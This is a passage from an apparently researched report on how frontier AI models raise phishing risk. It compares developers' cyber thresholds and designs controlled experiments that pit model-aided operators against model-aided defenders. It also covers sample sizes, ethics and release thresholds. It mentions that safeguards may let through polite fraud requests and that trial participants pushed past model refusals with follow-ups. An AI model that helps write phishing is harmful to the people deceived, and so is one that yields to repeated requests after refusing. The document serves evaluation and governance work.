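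| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Giving enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | As part of a high-impact attack |
| Microsoft, medium | Partly automating some tasks for a low-skilled person's phishing, spoofing or similar attacks | Named directly |
| OpenAI, high | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | As a step in an attack, or perhaps as a bottleneck itself |

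Of the four developers, only Microsoft names phishing, at the second of its four levels. To reach the "high" level, a model has to help people create and carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Microsoft therefore treats help with simple phishing as an early sign of risk, well below the most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's "high" threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" two kinds of automation, so it allows for other bottlenecks. Tailoring emails used to be a bottleneck in spear phishing. Depending on how OpenAI interprets the rule, a model that removed that bottleneck could arguably qualify even if it were bad at hacking, provided the resulting harm was severe enough for the framework to cover.

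The table's wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April of that year. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, so the wording may have changed by December.

Whether phishing alone could trigger the "high" threshold now matters less for OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as high for their cyber abilities, and it couldn't rule out that a later one had reached the critical level above that. A model that crosses the threshold through hacking gets extra safeguards regardless of how well it writes phishing emails, but companies need those safeguards to cover phishing too. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code may still allow a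 request for a polite message about a supplier's new bank details.

Anthropic's threshold in the Forum's comparison concerned the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as new exploits for unknown flaws, complex malicious software and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Ordinary phishing would not have met it. But the January wording comes from a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Anthropic has since revised the replacement several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

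Google DeepMind also has a separate category for harmful manipulation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that category or a similar one only at Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA. METR describes the risk as large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. Persuading an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice is also manipulation, but one such fraud is far from severe harm on a national scale.

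Developers handle phishing that falls below these thresholds through ordinary safeguards, such as usage rules, refusals and account monitoring. Meta says its other safety processes cover serious harms that don't meet its tests for a catastrophe, for instance because they unfold gradually or victims can partly recover. Many phishing losses fit that description. A developer can forbid phishing without a capability threshold, so this isn't necessarily a gap, but ordinary safeguards can't prevent the release of a model that increases phishing.

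Many small frauds can together do as much harm as one very costly intrusion. If a model helped 10,000 beginners steal an extra $5,000 each, the total would be $50 million. Frontier Model Forum members' thresholds mostly concern what a model enables one person or group to do, and the Forum treats uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers as an open question. It also notes that developers describe uplift with words such as "significant" and "material" without agreeing on what those words mean.

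### Benefits to defenders

The Forum's report says developers must weigh the benefits of their models to defenders, because many of the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. It adds that some frameworks include the effect on defenders in their risk assessments, and it recommends updating threat models (descriptions of how attackers might use AI) as the balance between the two sides changes.

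The report doesn't explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks. It gives no common unit for them, no minimum benefit and no rule for combining them. The Forum calls for research into evidence-based methods and says that policymakers and security experts, as well as companies, should have input on how much risk is acceptable. That is sensible, particularly since its members profit from releasing models. For now, a developer could cite benefits to defenders as a reason for release without having measured them.

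If a model reaches Meta's threshold for abilities that both attackers and defenders can use, Meta promises to "rigorously study the relative impact" on the two sides, given their actual motivation, funding and skill. It mentions faster sorting of security alerts as a possible benefit. Of the commitments in these documents, this comes closest to measuring a net effect, which a release decision could then use. But a model rated moderate, below the threshold, could change the balance in phishing without triggering this study.

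Developers can also try to change the balance by giving approved defenders stronger tools than the public gets, or earlier access to new models, as some already do. The Forum warns that criminals can fake credentials, that checking every applicant by hand is slow, and that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict entry requirements. The last problem is especially serious for phishing. A bank with a large security team could qualify easily, while a manufacturer with 60 employees and no security specialist might not, even though both receive phishing emails.

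## Designing an experiment that measures both sides together

Meta has promised to study a model's relative impact on attackers and defenders, which would require an experiment in which both sides can use the model at once. Researchers have mostly tested one side at a time, either by sending emails that bypass the filters and counting clicks, or by running detectors on emails that nobody was going to receive. The two kinds of result may not combine well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence can also speed up attacks, and can shift the balance between attack and defence in "sometimes unpredictable ways".

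### Four combinations of operators and defenders

Researchers would recruit people to play phishing operators and give a random half of them the model. They would also give it to a random half of the defenders. Each group of operators would then attack both groups of defenders, which makes four combinations.

| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operators without the model | The starting point | What defenders gain if operators don't change |
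| Operators with the model | What operators gain if defenders don't respond | The result when both sides have the model |

The net effect is the result when both sides use a model minus the result when neither does. The other two combinations show what each side gains when only it uses one. They also describe real situations, since some companies will adopt a model long after operators do.

All four combinations need the same outcome, which can be the number of compromises in a fixed period:

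compromises = N × d × s × u

N is the number of messages sent, d is the share delivered, and s is the share of delivered messages that lead the recipient to give the operator access, for example by entering a password. The last factor, u, is the share of these incidents that the security team fails to contain before a set deadline. The operators get fixed hours and a fixed budget, so a model that speeds up their writing increases N.

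The numbers in this example are invented. Operators send 10,000 messages in every combination and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the security team contains no attacks. The ordinary filter stops 90% of all phishing emails. The defenders' model-based filter stops 97% of those written without the operators' model and 95% of those written with it. Of the delivered emails, 4% of those written without the operators' model succeed, compared with 10% of those written with it.

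| | Ordinary filter | Model-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| Emails written without the model | 1,000 delivered × 4% = 40 | 300 delivered × 4% = 12 |
| Emails written with the model | 1,000 delivered × 10% = 100 | 500 delivered × 10% = 50 |

Suppose one team had measured only the emails and another only the filter. The first team would report that the model multiplies compromises by 2.5 (from 40 to 100), and the second that the filter multiplies them by 0.3 (from 40 to 12). Combining the two results predicts 40 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 30 compromises, 10 fewer than the original 40. In the joint test, there are 50, which is 10 more than the original. The prediction is too low because the second team tested its filter on old emails. The filter misses 3% of those but 5% of the new ones.

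A small change in the filter's catch rate can reverse the result. If the filter stopped 96% of the new emails, there would be 40 compromises and no net effect. The filter could also catch more than predicted. In the test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all the model-written emails but only 81% of ordinary phishing. If the filter in this example stopped 99% of the new emails, there would be 10 compromises instead of the predicted 30.

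Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and its direction can depend on how we combine the separate effects. Adding them instead of multiplying gives 40 + 60 − 28 = 72 compromises, so the joint result of 50 is worse for defenders than multiplication predicts but better than addition predicts. Multiplication makes more sense here because an attack has to get through one stage after another. But researchers should publish all four counts so readers don't have to rely on that choice.

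### Who plays the operators

Uplift studies are most common in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, novices without AI, novices with language models, and models working alone. It also included several kinds of novice and gave them several models. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing at least people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition matters for phishing because comparing its emails with those a beginner writes using the model shows whether the beginner adds anything.

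A phishing experiment should include both novices and experts, because a model may help them to very different degrees. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges, half of them with leading models of 2025. On the easiest challenge, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills.

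Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. If the participants were split evenly between two skill levels, each group had about 40 people, and the margin of error for a difference in completion rates could be as large as 22 percentage points. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this comparison leaves out everyone who gave up. If AI helped weaker novices finish, the finishers with and without AI weren't equally skilled.

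Researchers can't recruit working criminals. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviewees described using students, professionals or subject experts as stand-ins, whose motives differ from a real attacker's. Paying participants for each successful email would bring their motives closer to a criminal's, but it would also give those working without the model a reason to secretly use a chatbot.

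Such cheating makes a model look less useful than it is. If a fifth of the operators without the model secretly used it, the group's success rate in the example would rise from 4% to 5.2%, and the measured gain would shrink from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating. Excluding the cheaters from the analysis can introduce a new bias, since they may have been the most determined participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

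One of the interviewed experts expected complete beginners to gain little from a model at first, but to do much better after six months of learning to use it. An experiment with untrained novices would therefore measure how much a model helps beginners today, but could underestimate how much it will help a year after release. Researchers could give some novices a few weeks of practice first and report their results separately.

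### What the comparison groups have

"Without the model" can mean several things, and each answers a different question.

| The new model compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A search engine and ordinary software | Uplift |
| The best model already available | Marginal uplift |
| One older open-weight model, the same in every study | How far models have advanced since that model |

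The search-engine group is hard to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines now include AI and that the web contains a lot of AI-written text. Researchers can switch off AI summaries where possible. Where they can't, they should describe the group as having today's ordinary tools.

The fixed older model would reveal the total of many small increases, which one interviewed expert called the "boiling frog" problem. An open-weight model suits this purpose because researchers can keep an unchanged copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it runs online.

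The experiment also needs baselines for defenders. Gmail's filter already uses a language model, so a company that adds a new model to it may gain much less than one whose filter uses simple rules. Testing the new model only against an outdated filter would exaggerate its benefit to most companies.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose reporting uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. In the worked example, this ratio is 2.5 for operators facing the ordinary filter. When people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. That rule would mislead in a small phishing experiment, because an operator with a true success rate of 4% who sends 20 emails has a 44% chance of no successes. An infinite ratio might only mean that the operator sent too few emails. Reporting the difference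 in compromises with and without AI, along with its margin of error, avoids this problem.

### Equal budgets, fixed settings and ordinary mail

Operators who use the model should have the same time and money as operators who don't, and the same applies to defenders. The cost of using the model comes out of that budget. Operators and defenders don't need equal budgets, because real criminals and companies don't have them, but researchers should publish both budgets.

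Researchers should also use the same model version throughout and record every refusal. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was preparing its study. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

Researchers also need to decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. A test with safeguards estimates the effect of the product a company plans to offer, but for an open-weight model, the version without safeguards is more relevant.

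Litvak's results show that the performance of a defender's detector depends heavily on its standing instructions, so the researchers should finalize these instructions, the cut-off score and the list of trusted senders before the first email arrives. The emails must pass through the filters without exemption.

The comparison is fair only if both filters wrongly flag the same share of legitimate messages. Researchers can match these rates using the company's own current mail, including real invoices and password resets. They run each filter in the background, recording its verdicts without blocking anything, and adjust the cut-offs until both flag, say, one legitimate message in 1,000. The simulated phishing should then make up only a small part of normal traffic, so that analysts don't start to assume that reports are tests.

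Researchers should name the number of compromises as the main outcome before they start. Clicks alone would overstate the damage. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of the participants clicked the link in the first test email and 17% entered data, so about a third of those who clicked entered nothing. The page behind the link should record only that someone submitted the form and never store the password, though researchers then can't tell a real password from one that a suspicious employee made up.

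If compromises rise when both sides have the model, the number and timing of staff reports and entered passwords can help show whether the filter, the employees or the analysts were responsible.

### Several rounds

A single round tests a filter on a kind of email it hasn't processed before, sent by operators who have no experience with that filter. In practice, both sides soon gain that experience, so the side that wins the first round may not win later ones.

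In the worked example, there are 50 compromises in the first round when both sides have the model. Suppose the defenders then retrain their filter on the emails that employees reported, and it stops 97% of new emails instead of 95%. Compromises fall to 30. If the operators then notice that fewer emails succeed and change their approach, and the filter stops only 94% in the third round, compromises rise to 60. Suppose there are 40 compromises in each round when neither side has the model. An experiment that stopped after the second round would find no net effect, because 50 and 30 average 40. Over all three rounds the average is about 47, which is 7 more than without the model.

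Each side should see only what it would see in a real attack. Operators learn which links people followed and which passwords they entered, but not the filter's scores. Defenders learn what employees reported and what the analysts found. Both get a fixed budget for adapting. The groups without the model should go through the same rounds, because people also improve with practice.

Employees also learn from the simulations. If the same people receive an email in every round, a fall in compromises may come from their experience rather than the filter. Researchers can solve this by sending each round to employees who haven't yet taken part, or by giving every combination the same number of emails and comparing them only within a round.

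### How many people the experiment needs

To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (zα + zβ)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

recipients. The value of zα depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and zβ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With the usual 5% level and 80% power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. Telling 4% from 10% then takes about 280 recipients per group, but telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

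Researchers disagree about whether the usual values are strict enough. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. It allows a less strict level for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues are more worried about missing a real danger, and ask for 95% power at the 5% significance level.

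| Rates to tell apart | 5% level, 80% power | 0.5% level, 80% power | 5% level, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 10% | 280 | 475 | 465 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 6,500 | 6,400 |
| 9% and 10% | 13,500 | 22,900 | 22,300 |

Either standard increases the sample by about two thirds. For a release decision, the case for high power seems stronger, because people could easily mistake a null result from an underpowered study for evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any increase larger than a limit set in advance. However, their example of an effect worth detecting, a fivefold uplift, is much too large for phishing, where a 20% rise in compromises across thousands of companies would matter.

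The last row of the table shows that measuring marginal uplift requires a much larger experiment. If an older model already gives operators a 9% success rate, detecting a new model's increase to 10% takes almost 50 times as many recipients as detecting the jump from 4% to 10%.

The required sample size also depends on the starting click rate. Detecting a 20% relative increase takes about 10,300 recipients per group if the starting rate is 4%, but about 2,100 if it is 16.7%, the median click rate in *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, which covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals. A small pilot to estimate the company's own rate is therefore worth running.

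Sending 10,000 messages per combination would be far too few to measure the net effect in the worked example. The difference between 40 and 50 compromises has a margin of error of about 19, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 70,000 messages in each of the two combinations. The filters would block most of them, letting through about 7,000 emails written without the model and 3,500 written with it. Experiments of this size are possible. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, nearly 118,000 in total.

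According to *Principles and Guidelines*, detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. Measuring the net effect avoids this problem because it compares only two of the four combinations. A team that can't run all four should compare both sides having the model with neither side having it. This would show whether compromises rose, but not which side was responsible.

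**Whole departments.** Colleagues warn one another about suspicious emails, and they may share the analysts who handle their reports. Researchers may therefore have to assign whole departments to a combination. People in one department tend to behave alike, so each additional colleague provides less new information. With m people per department, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

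where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave identically.

In Pistachio's data, the share of users who clicked at least once over a year ranged from 26% in design departments to 41% in construction. The spread across 18 types of department gives a rough estimate of 0.008 for ρ. The value could be higher within a single company, because Pistachio's figures combine many companies and so average out local habits. The table assumes departments of 50 people and uses two possible values of ρ.

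| Rates to tell apart | Individuals assigned | Departments, ρ = 0.01 | Departments, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 10% | 280 | 420 | 970 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 5,700 | 13,200 |

At the higher value, telling 10% from 12% would take about 265 departments per group, more than almost any company has. Researchers would need to combine many organisations, as *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) did by sending 68,743 simulated emails across 36 of them. Researchers can also limit warnings between colleagues by putting them in different groups. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) randomly divided a company's staff into 30 groups so that people in the same department were less likely to discuss the tests. This works for testing a filter, which can treat each mailbox differently, but not for testing analysts who serve the whole company.

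**The number of operators.** Emails by the same person also resemble one another, so the same correction applies to operators. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group with two groups. If ρ is 0.05 for operators, 55 of them can never provide more information than 55 / 0.05 = 1,100 independent emails, however many each sends. That is enough to distinguish rates of 4% and 10%, but distinguishing 10% from 12% would take at least 190 operators per group.

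*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, concludes after trial runs with volunteers that sizing samples for statistical power and running formal tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no answer. This is persuasive for laboratory work, where each participant takes a long time and can fail in many ways. But phishing produces thousands of countable outcomes at low cost, and whether the model helps attackers or defenders more can depend on one percentage point in a filter's detection rate, which a description of behaviour would not reveal. To explain a result, researchers can still record how operators use the model.

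### Consent, deception and control of the tools

Employees who know that a particular email is a test won't behave normally, so the experiment has to involve some deception. Researchers can limit it by announcing that tests will happen during the year without saying when. Staff in *Phishing in Organizations* knew that their employer might send simulated phishing, but not that researchers were studying the results. *Principles and Guidelines* requires an ethics board to approve any deception and researchers to explain it to participants afterwards.

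Employers often don't ask for consent. According to *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, they don't need it if the simulation counts as training or a risk assessment. Czybik and colleagues relied on a similar argument in Braunschweig, where nobody could opt out of the training. They considered the extra risk minimal because the university would have sent generic phishing anyway and they had read every tailored email before sending it. The first reason applies only to the 4,331 generic emails, because the university would not otherwise have sent the 3,410 tailored ones. An experiment that compares ways of deceiving people is research even when it takes place during training, and an independent board should review whatever it adds to the training.

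The staff's elected representatives in Braunschweig approved the exercise on condition that nobody could link a click to a person. This protected employees from punishment, but they also couldn't withdraw their data, because the researchers couldn't tell whose data to delete. Czybik and colleagues put anonymity first and say that others shouldn't treat their choice as a general template. A possible solution is to put a random code in each email and keep no list of who received which code. An employee who still had the email could then use the code to ask for the matching record to be deleted without giving a name.

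Simulated phishing can harm employees even when no one is identified. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* cancelled one simulated email, a fake request from the chief executive, because it caused confusion. The hospital study warns that simulations can cause anger, mistrust and fear of dismissal, and can lead employees to ignore genuine official emails. Ignoring genuine emails also weakens security, so researchers should count the legitimate emails that staff wrongly report or ignore. They should also rule out some topics in advance, such as dismissals and medical results, and agree on what would make them stop the experiment.

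*Phishing your staff*, a guide from the British research centre CREST, recommends that simulations train people rather than catch them out, and that they give feedback when people need it. Immediate feedback is kinder to employees and more useful, but it spoils later rounds if they tell their colleagues. Sending each round to new departments would allow immediate feedback while protecting later rounds.

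The choice of employee information also raises a privacy problem. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that trains a language model on its staff's emails to make simulated phishing more realistic. Such a test would imitate an intruder who had already taken over an account, but it would use private emails for a purpose their writers never agreed to. Public information is less intrusive, though participants playing the operators still shouldn't be allowed to keep the profiles they build.

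Those participants should also never send anything themselves. They can submit their emails to the researchers, who remove harmful content and send the rest. In Braunschweig this check removed only four emails. Francia and colleagues had no documented check before their participants saw the model's messages, and inspected the messages informally afterwards. Whoever checks the emails shouldn't know which ones came from a model, because treating one group more strictly would distort the comparison.

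*Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering AI access to the comparison group once a study ends. That would be fair to the analysts who worked without a useful tool, but there is no good reason to offer a phishing tool to the people who played operators without one.

Czybik and colleagues offer their tool's code only to security institutions and academic partners, after an ethical review and under a confidentiality agreement. This probably delays misuse more than it prevents it, since they describe the method as straightforward to implement. Researchers can publish the counts, budgets, model versions and error rates, which readers need to judge the result, but restrict access to the emails, the tool and anything that shows how to get past a particular filter. Paskov and colleagues report support for such tiered access among the experts they interviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that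 national AI safety institutes keep detailed study plans in a secure register and review them before each study begins.

### Cheaper substitutes

A full experiment could take many months, and the model might be out of date by the end. Researchers can answer part of the question with several faster methods.

| Substitute | What it can measure | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Running stored emails from both groups of operators through both filters | The share delivered in all four combinations | How people respond |
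| Asking volunteers to rate emails | Which emails seem more convincing | Behaviour in a busy inbox |
| Using models as simulated recipients | Faults in the design, rough rankings | Evidence about people |
| Introducing a defensive tool in stages | The tool's effect on real attacks | Control over what operators use |
| Predicting uplift from benchmark scores | A quick estimate for a new version | Abilities that the benchmarks don't cover |

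Running stored emails through the filters probably yields the most information for the effort. It needs no employees or deception, and it would have revealed the crucial difference between detection rates of 97% and 95% in the worked example. Telling those rates apart takes about 1,500 emails of each kind. Researchers could then combine the share of each kind that gets through with success rates from an earlier click experiment. The combined figure would be wrong if the emails that a filter misses are more convincing than the rest, which researchers could discover only by delivering those emails to people.

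Surveys avoid most of the ethical problems. Francia and colleagues told participants that the messages were fictional and written by AI, and showed the messages only in the questionnaire.

Simulated recipients cost even less. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested testing a study on AI agents before recruiting people, which could expose unclear instructions or a task that is too easy. The paper warns against replacing human participants with agents.

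Companies already introduce new filters in stages, one office at a time. If the order is unrelated to the offices' risk, the offices still waiting serve as a comparison group. This staged introduction is the only substitute that measures real attacks, and it doesn't require deceiving employees. It can't show the effect of giving operators the model, because nobody knows which of them already have it. Real compromises are also rare, so a single company might wait years for enough of them.

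Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical formula to predict a new model version's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a limit. The formula has to be fitted to earlier uplift studies, and phishing has almost none. With five past studies and five benchmarks, it could fit the old results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. Researchers would need to run a few full experiments before using this method for phishing.

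## Using the result in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how many more or fewer phishing attacks will succeed if it releases the model than if it doesn't. A measured net effect doesn't by itself answer this, because phishing operators can already download open-weight models.

### What one release adds

Suppose experiments with a group of companies find 40 compromises a month when neither side has a model, 50 when both have the new one, and 48 when both have the best open-weight model instead. The new model adds 10 compromises a month compared with no model, but withholding it would prevent only 2, because the other 8 would happen anyway with the open-weight model.

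This assumes that operators would use the open-weight model. If half of them wouldn't set one up, the count without the release might be about 44, and the release would add 6 a month. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about safeguards. A company that relaxes its own safeguards because a rival's are weak can increase total risk by exposing more users to a risky model.

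Withholding the model helps only until phishing operators can download one that is as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between proprietary and open-weight models on an index of general ability. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

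Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag for general ability since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for cyber abilities at six to seven months. The table shows how many compromises the developer would prevent by withholding the model for each of these periods. The last column assumes that the best open-weight model leads to 42 compromises a month instead of 48.

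| Lag | Prevented, open-weight model at 48 | Prevented, open-weight model at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi at release) | 4 | 17 |
| 93 days (Kimi on December 3) | 6 | 24 |
| 4 months (general average) | 8 | 32 |
| 6 to 7 months (cyber abilities) | 12 to 14 | 48 to 56 |

None of these lags measures phishing ability. Small open-weight models already wrote emails fairly well in Braunschweig, so the lag may be shorter for writing emails than for running a whole campaign with research and replies. The calculation also assumes that open-weight models keep catching up at the same pace.

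A developer that plans to publish its model's weights can't treat the lag as a fact outside its control, because its own release may end the lag. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole approach, calling marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. If two developers each hold a model like the one in the example, and each releases it because the other probably will, both are using a marginal comparison to justify an increase they could have avoided together. The objection is strong against counting models that competitors might release, but weaker against counting open-weight models that people have already downloaded, since no developer can take those back.

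Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 used competitors' models as a point of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. To make this comparison properly, a developer has to know how capable a competitor's proprietary model is and how well its safeguards work, but competitors don't disclose all of this. An open-weight model is a better baseline because anyone can test it directly.

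### Writing a usable threshold

Existing thresholds rarely say what a developer would have to measure. A threshold for phishing could read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

General release goes ahead only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in compromises is below 5%. The increase is relative to the open-weight model that leads to the most compromises among those public on the test date. The estimate covers the first three months after release and assumes that 40% of companies use the new model for defence.

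A few developers have defined numerical thresholds in terms of cost or time. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. In an early framework, OpenAI proposed a threshold of more than a twofold time saving on important hacking tasks, but later dropped it.

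Neither rule covers phishing, and a rule based on cost would work badly for it. By the profit model's figures, automation cut the cost per click 13-fold among the volunteers but only 1.3-fold in Braunschweig. The same tenfold rule would restrict a model in the first case and clear it in the second, mostly because the human writers took different amounts of time. Compromises are harder to measure than costs but much closer to the harm.

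If the developer tests one group of companies for a month in each condition and compromises rise from 48 to 50, the increase of 2 has a margin of error of about 19. The interval therefore runs from a fall of 17 to a rise of 21. A rule based on the upper end would block the release, while one based on the lower end would allow it.

With 200 such groups in each condition, the margin shrinks to 1.4, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 extra compromises a month. The two rules still disagree, because the 5% limit of 2.4 falls inside that interval. The upper-end rule is better for a release decision because it gives the developer a reason to run a large test, whereas a small test is more likely to pass under the lower-end rule. However, the upper-end rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model. If the true increase is 2, showing that it is below 2.4 would take more than 2,000 groups.

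**Defender adoption.** Suppose the difference of 2 arises because operators' use of the new model adds 7 compromises a month, while defenders' use prevents 5 if every company adopts it. If a share a of companies adopts it, the monthly change is

7 − 5a

At 40% adoption, the release adds 5 compromises a month, or 10%, and the model fails the test. At full adoption it adds 2, or 4%. Since companies adopt new tools slowly, a developer that assumes full adoption on the first day will underestimate the harm.

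**The time horizon.** If adoption stays at 40% and an equally good open-weight model appears after three months, companies will suffer 53 compromises a month from then on, with or without the release. The release will have added 15 compromises in total, an increase of 10% over three months, 5% over six months and 2.4% over a year. A developer could therefore get a model under the 5% limit just by choosing a longer period. To prevent this, the developer should set the horizon before the test and make it no longer than the expected lag before an equally good open-weight model appears.

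Even with a well-specified threshold, a model at 4.9% passes and one at 5.1% fails. Jackson and colleagues criticise such yes-or-no limits and propose estimating the probability of an intolerable outcome with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities for how each affects the others. The variables could include how convincing the emails are, how many of them filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. A developer could then report, for example, a 15% chance that compromises will rise by more than 5%, and update that figure when a new open-weight model appears. But Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into these probabilities. Until there is one, much of the network would depend on expert guesses, and a measured interval would be easier to check.

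### Relative change or total losses

An experiment can measure relative change directly, but a limit on relative change ignores how common the crime is. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. A release that increased such losses by 2% for three months would stay within a 5% limit and still cost victims about $15 million. A model that doubled a rare scam costing $100,000 a quarter would exceed the limit while adding only $100,000 in losses.

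A limit on total losses works better for these two cases, but the developer has to estimate how many companies are exposed and what each compromise costs. Both estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. The limit also becomes stricter as crime grows for other reasons, because the same percentage increase then adds more to total losses.

Small relative increases also accumulate if the developer compares each model only with existing ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the risks of this kind of baseline. Ten releases that each add 4% would all pass a 5% limit but together raise compromises by 48%. A principle in European transport regulation would prevent this accumulation. Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Applied to phishing, it would block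 any model that raised the number of compromises above 48.

Such a rule seems too strict for a general-purpose model with many other benefits. A reasonable compromise would combine a relative limit for each release, a limit on estimated total losses, and a limit on the increase since a fixed date. A model that exceeded any of them would need extra safeguards.

### Matching the action to the result

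Developers have more choices than releasing a model or withholding it. Which one makes sense depends on how much compromises changed and why.

| Result | Suitable action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no increase, even with low adoption | General release | Adoption or attacks may differ from the test |
| Defenders gain, but operators gain more | Earlier access for defenders | Large companies may benefit first |
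| Operators gain mainly by sending more messages | Account monitoring and limits on volume | Legitimate bulk senders look similar |
| Operators gain mainly from one feature, such as automated research on named people | Restricting that feature | Defenders and other customers lose it too |
| Large increase and a long lag | Delay | The benefit ends when open-weight models catch up |

In the example, giving the model only to defenders would reduce compromises from 48 to 43 a month if every company used it, or to 46 at 40% adoption. General release would raise them to 50 with full adoption, or 53 at 40%. Defenders-first access prevents 7 compromises a month compared with general release, whatever the level of adoption. It also gives companies time to install the tools before operators get similar help.

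The developer has to choose which defensive uses to support first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who divides spending between discovery and response, and an attacker who reacts. When attacks cost the attacker very little, the best plan puts all the extra money into faster response. In the model's own units, this plan gave an expected time under compromise of 0.30 and a total cost to the defender of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a plan that could improve only discovery. The numbers depend on the chosen parameters, and the model isn't specific to phishing. But if it applies, developers should prioritize tools that contain hijacked accounts as phishing gets cheaper.

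Delaying a release is most useful if companies strengthen their defenses in the meantime. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that the speed of phishing depends on how quickly people fall for it, which AI may not speed up much. Defenders can slow down risky actions by requiring a person's approval or limiting transfers. For example, a company could use a three-month delay to introduce a second approval for changed bank details, which would work against phishing emails written by any model.

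Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it can catch an operator whose requests each seem harmless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define abusive patterns without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research. If the experiment shows that the new model mainly makes each message more persuasive, monitoring will also help less, because an operator can do more damage with a few requests.

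A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can delay publication or give defenders early access, but it gives up the other options. The same test result therefore justifies more caution before publishing weights than before launching an online service.

### Whether phishing should count at all

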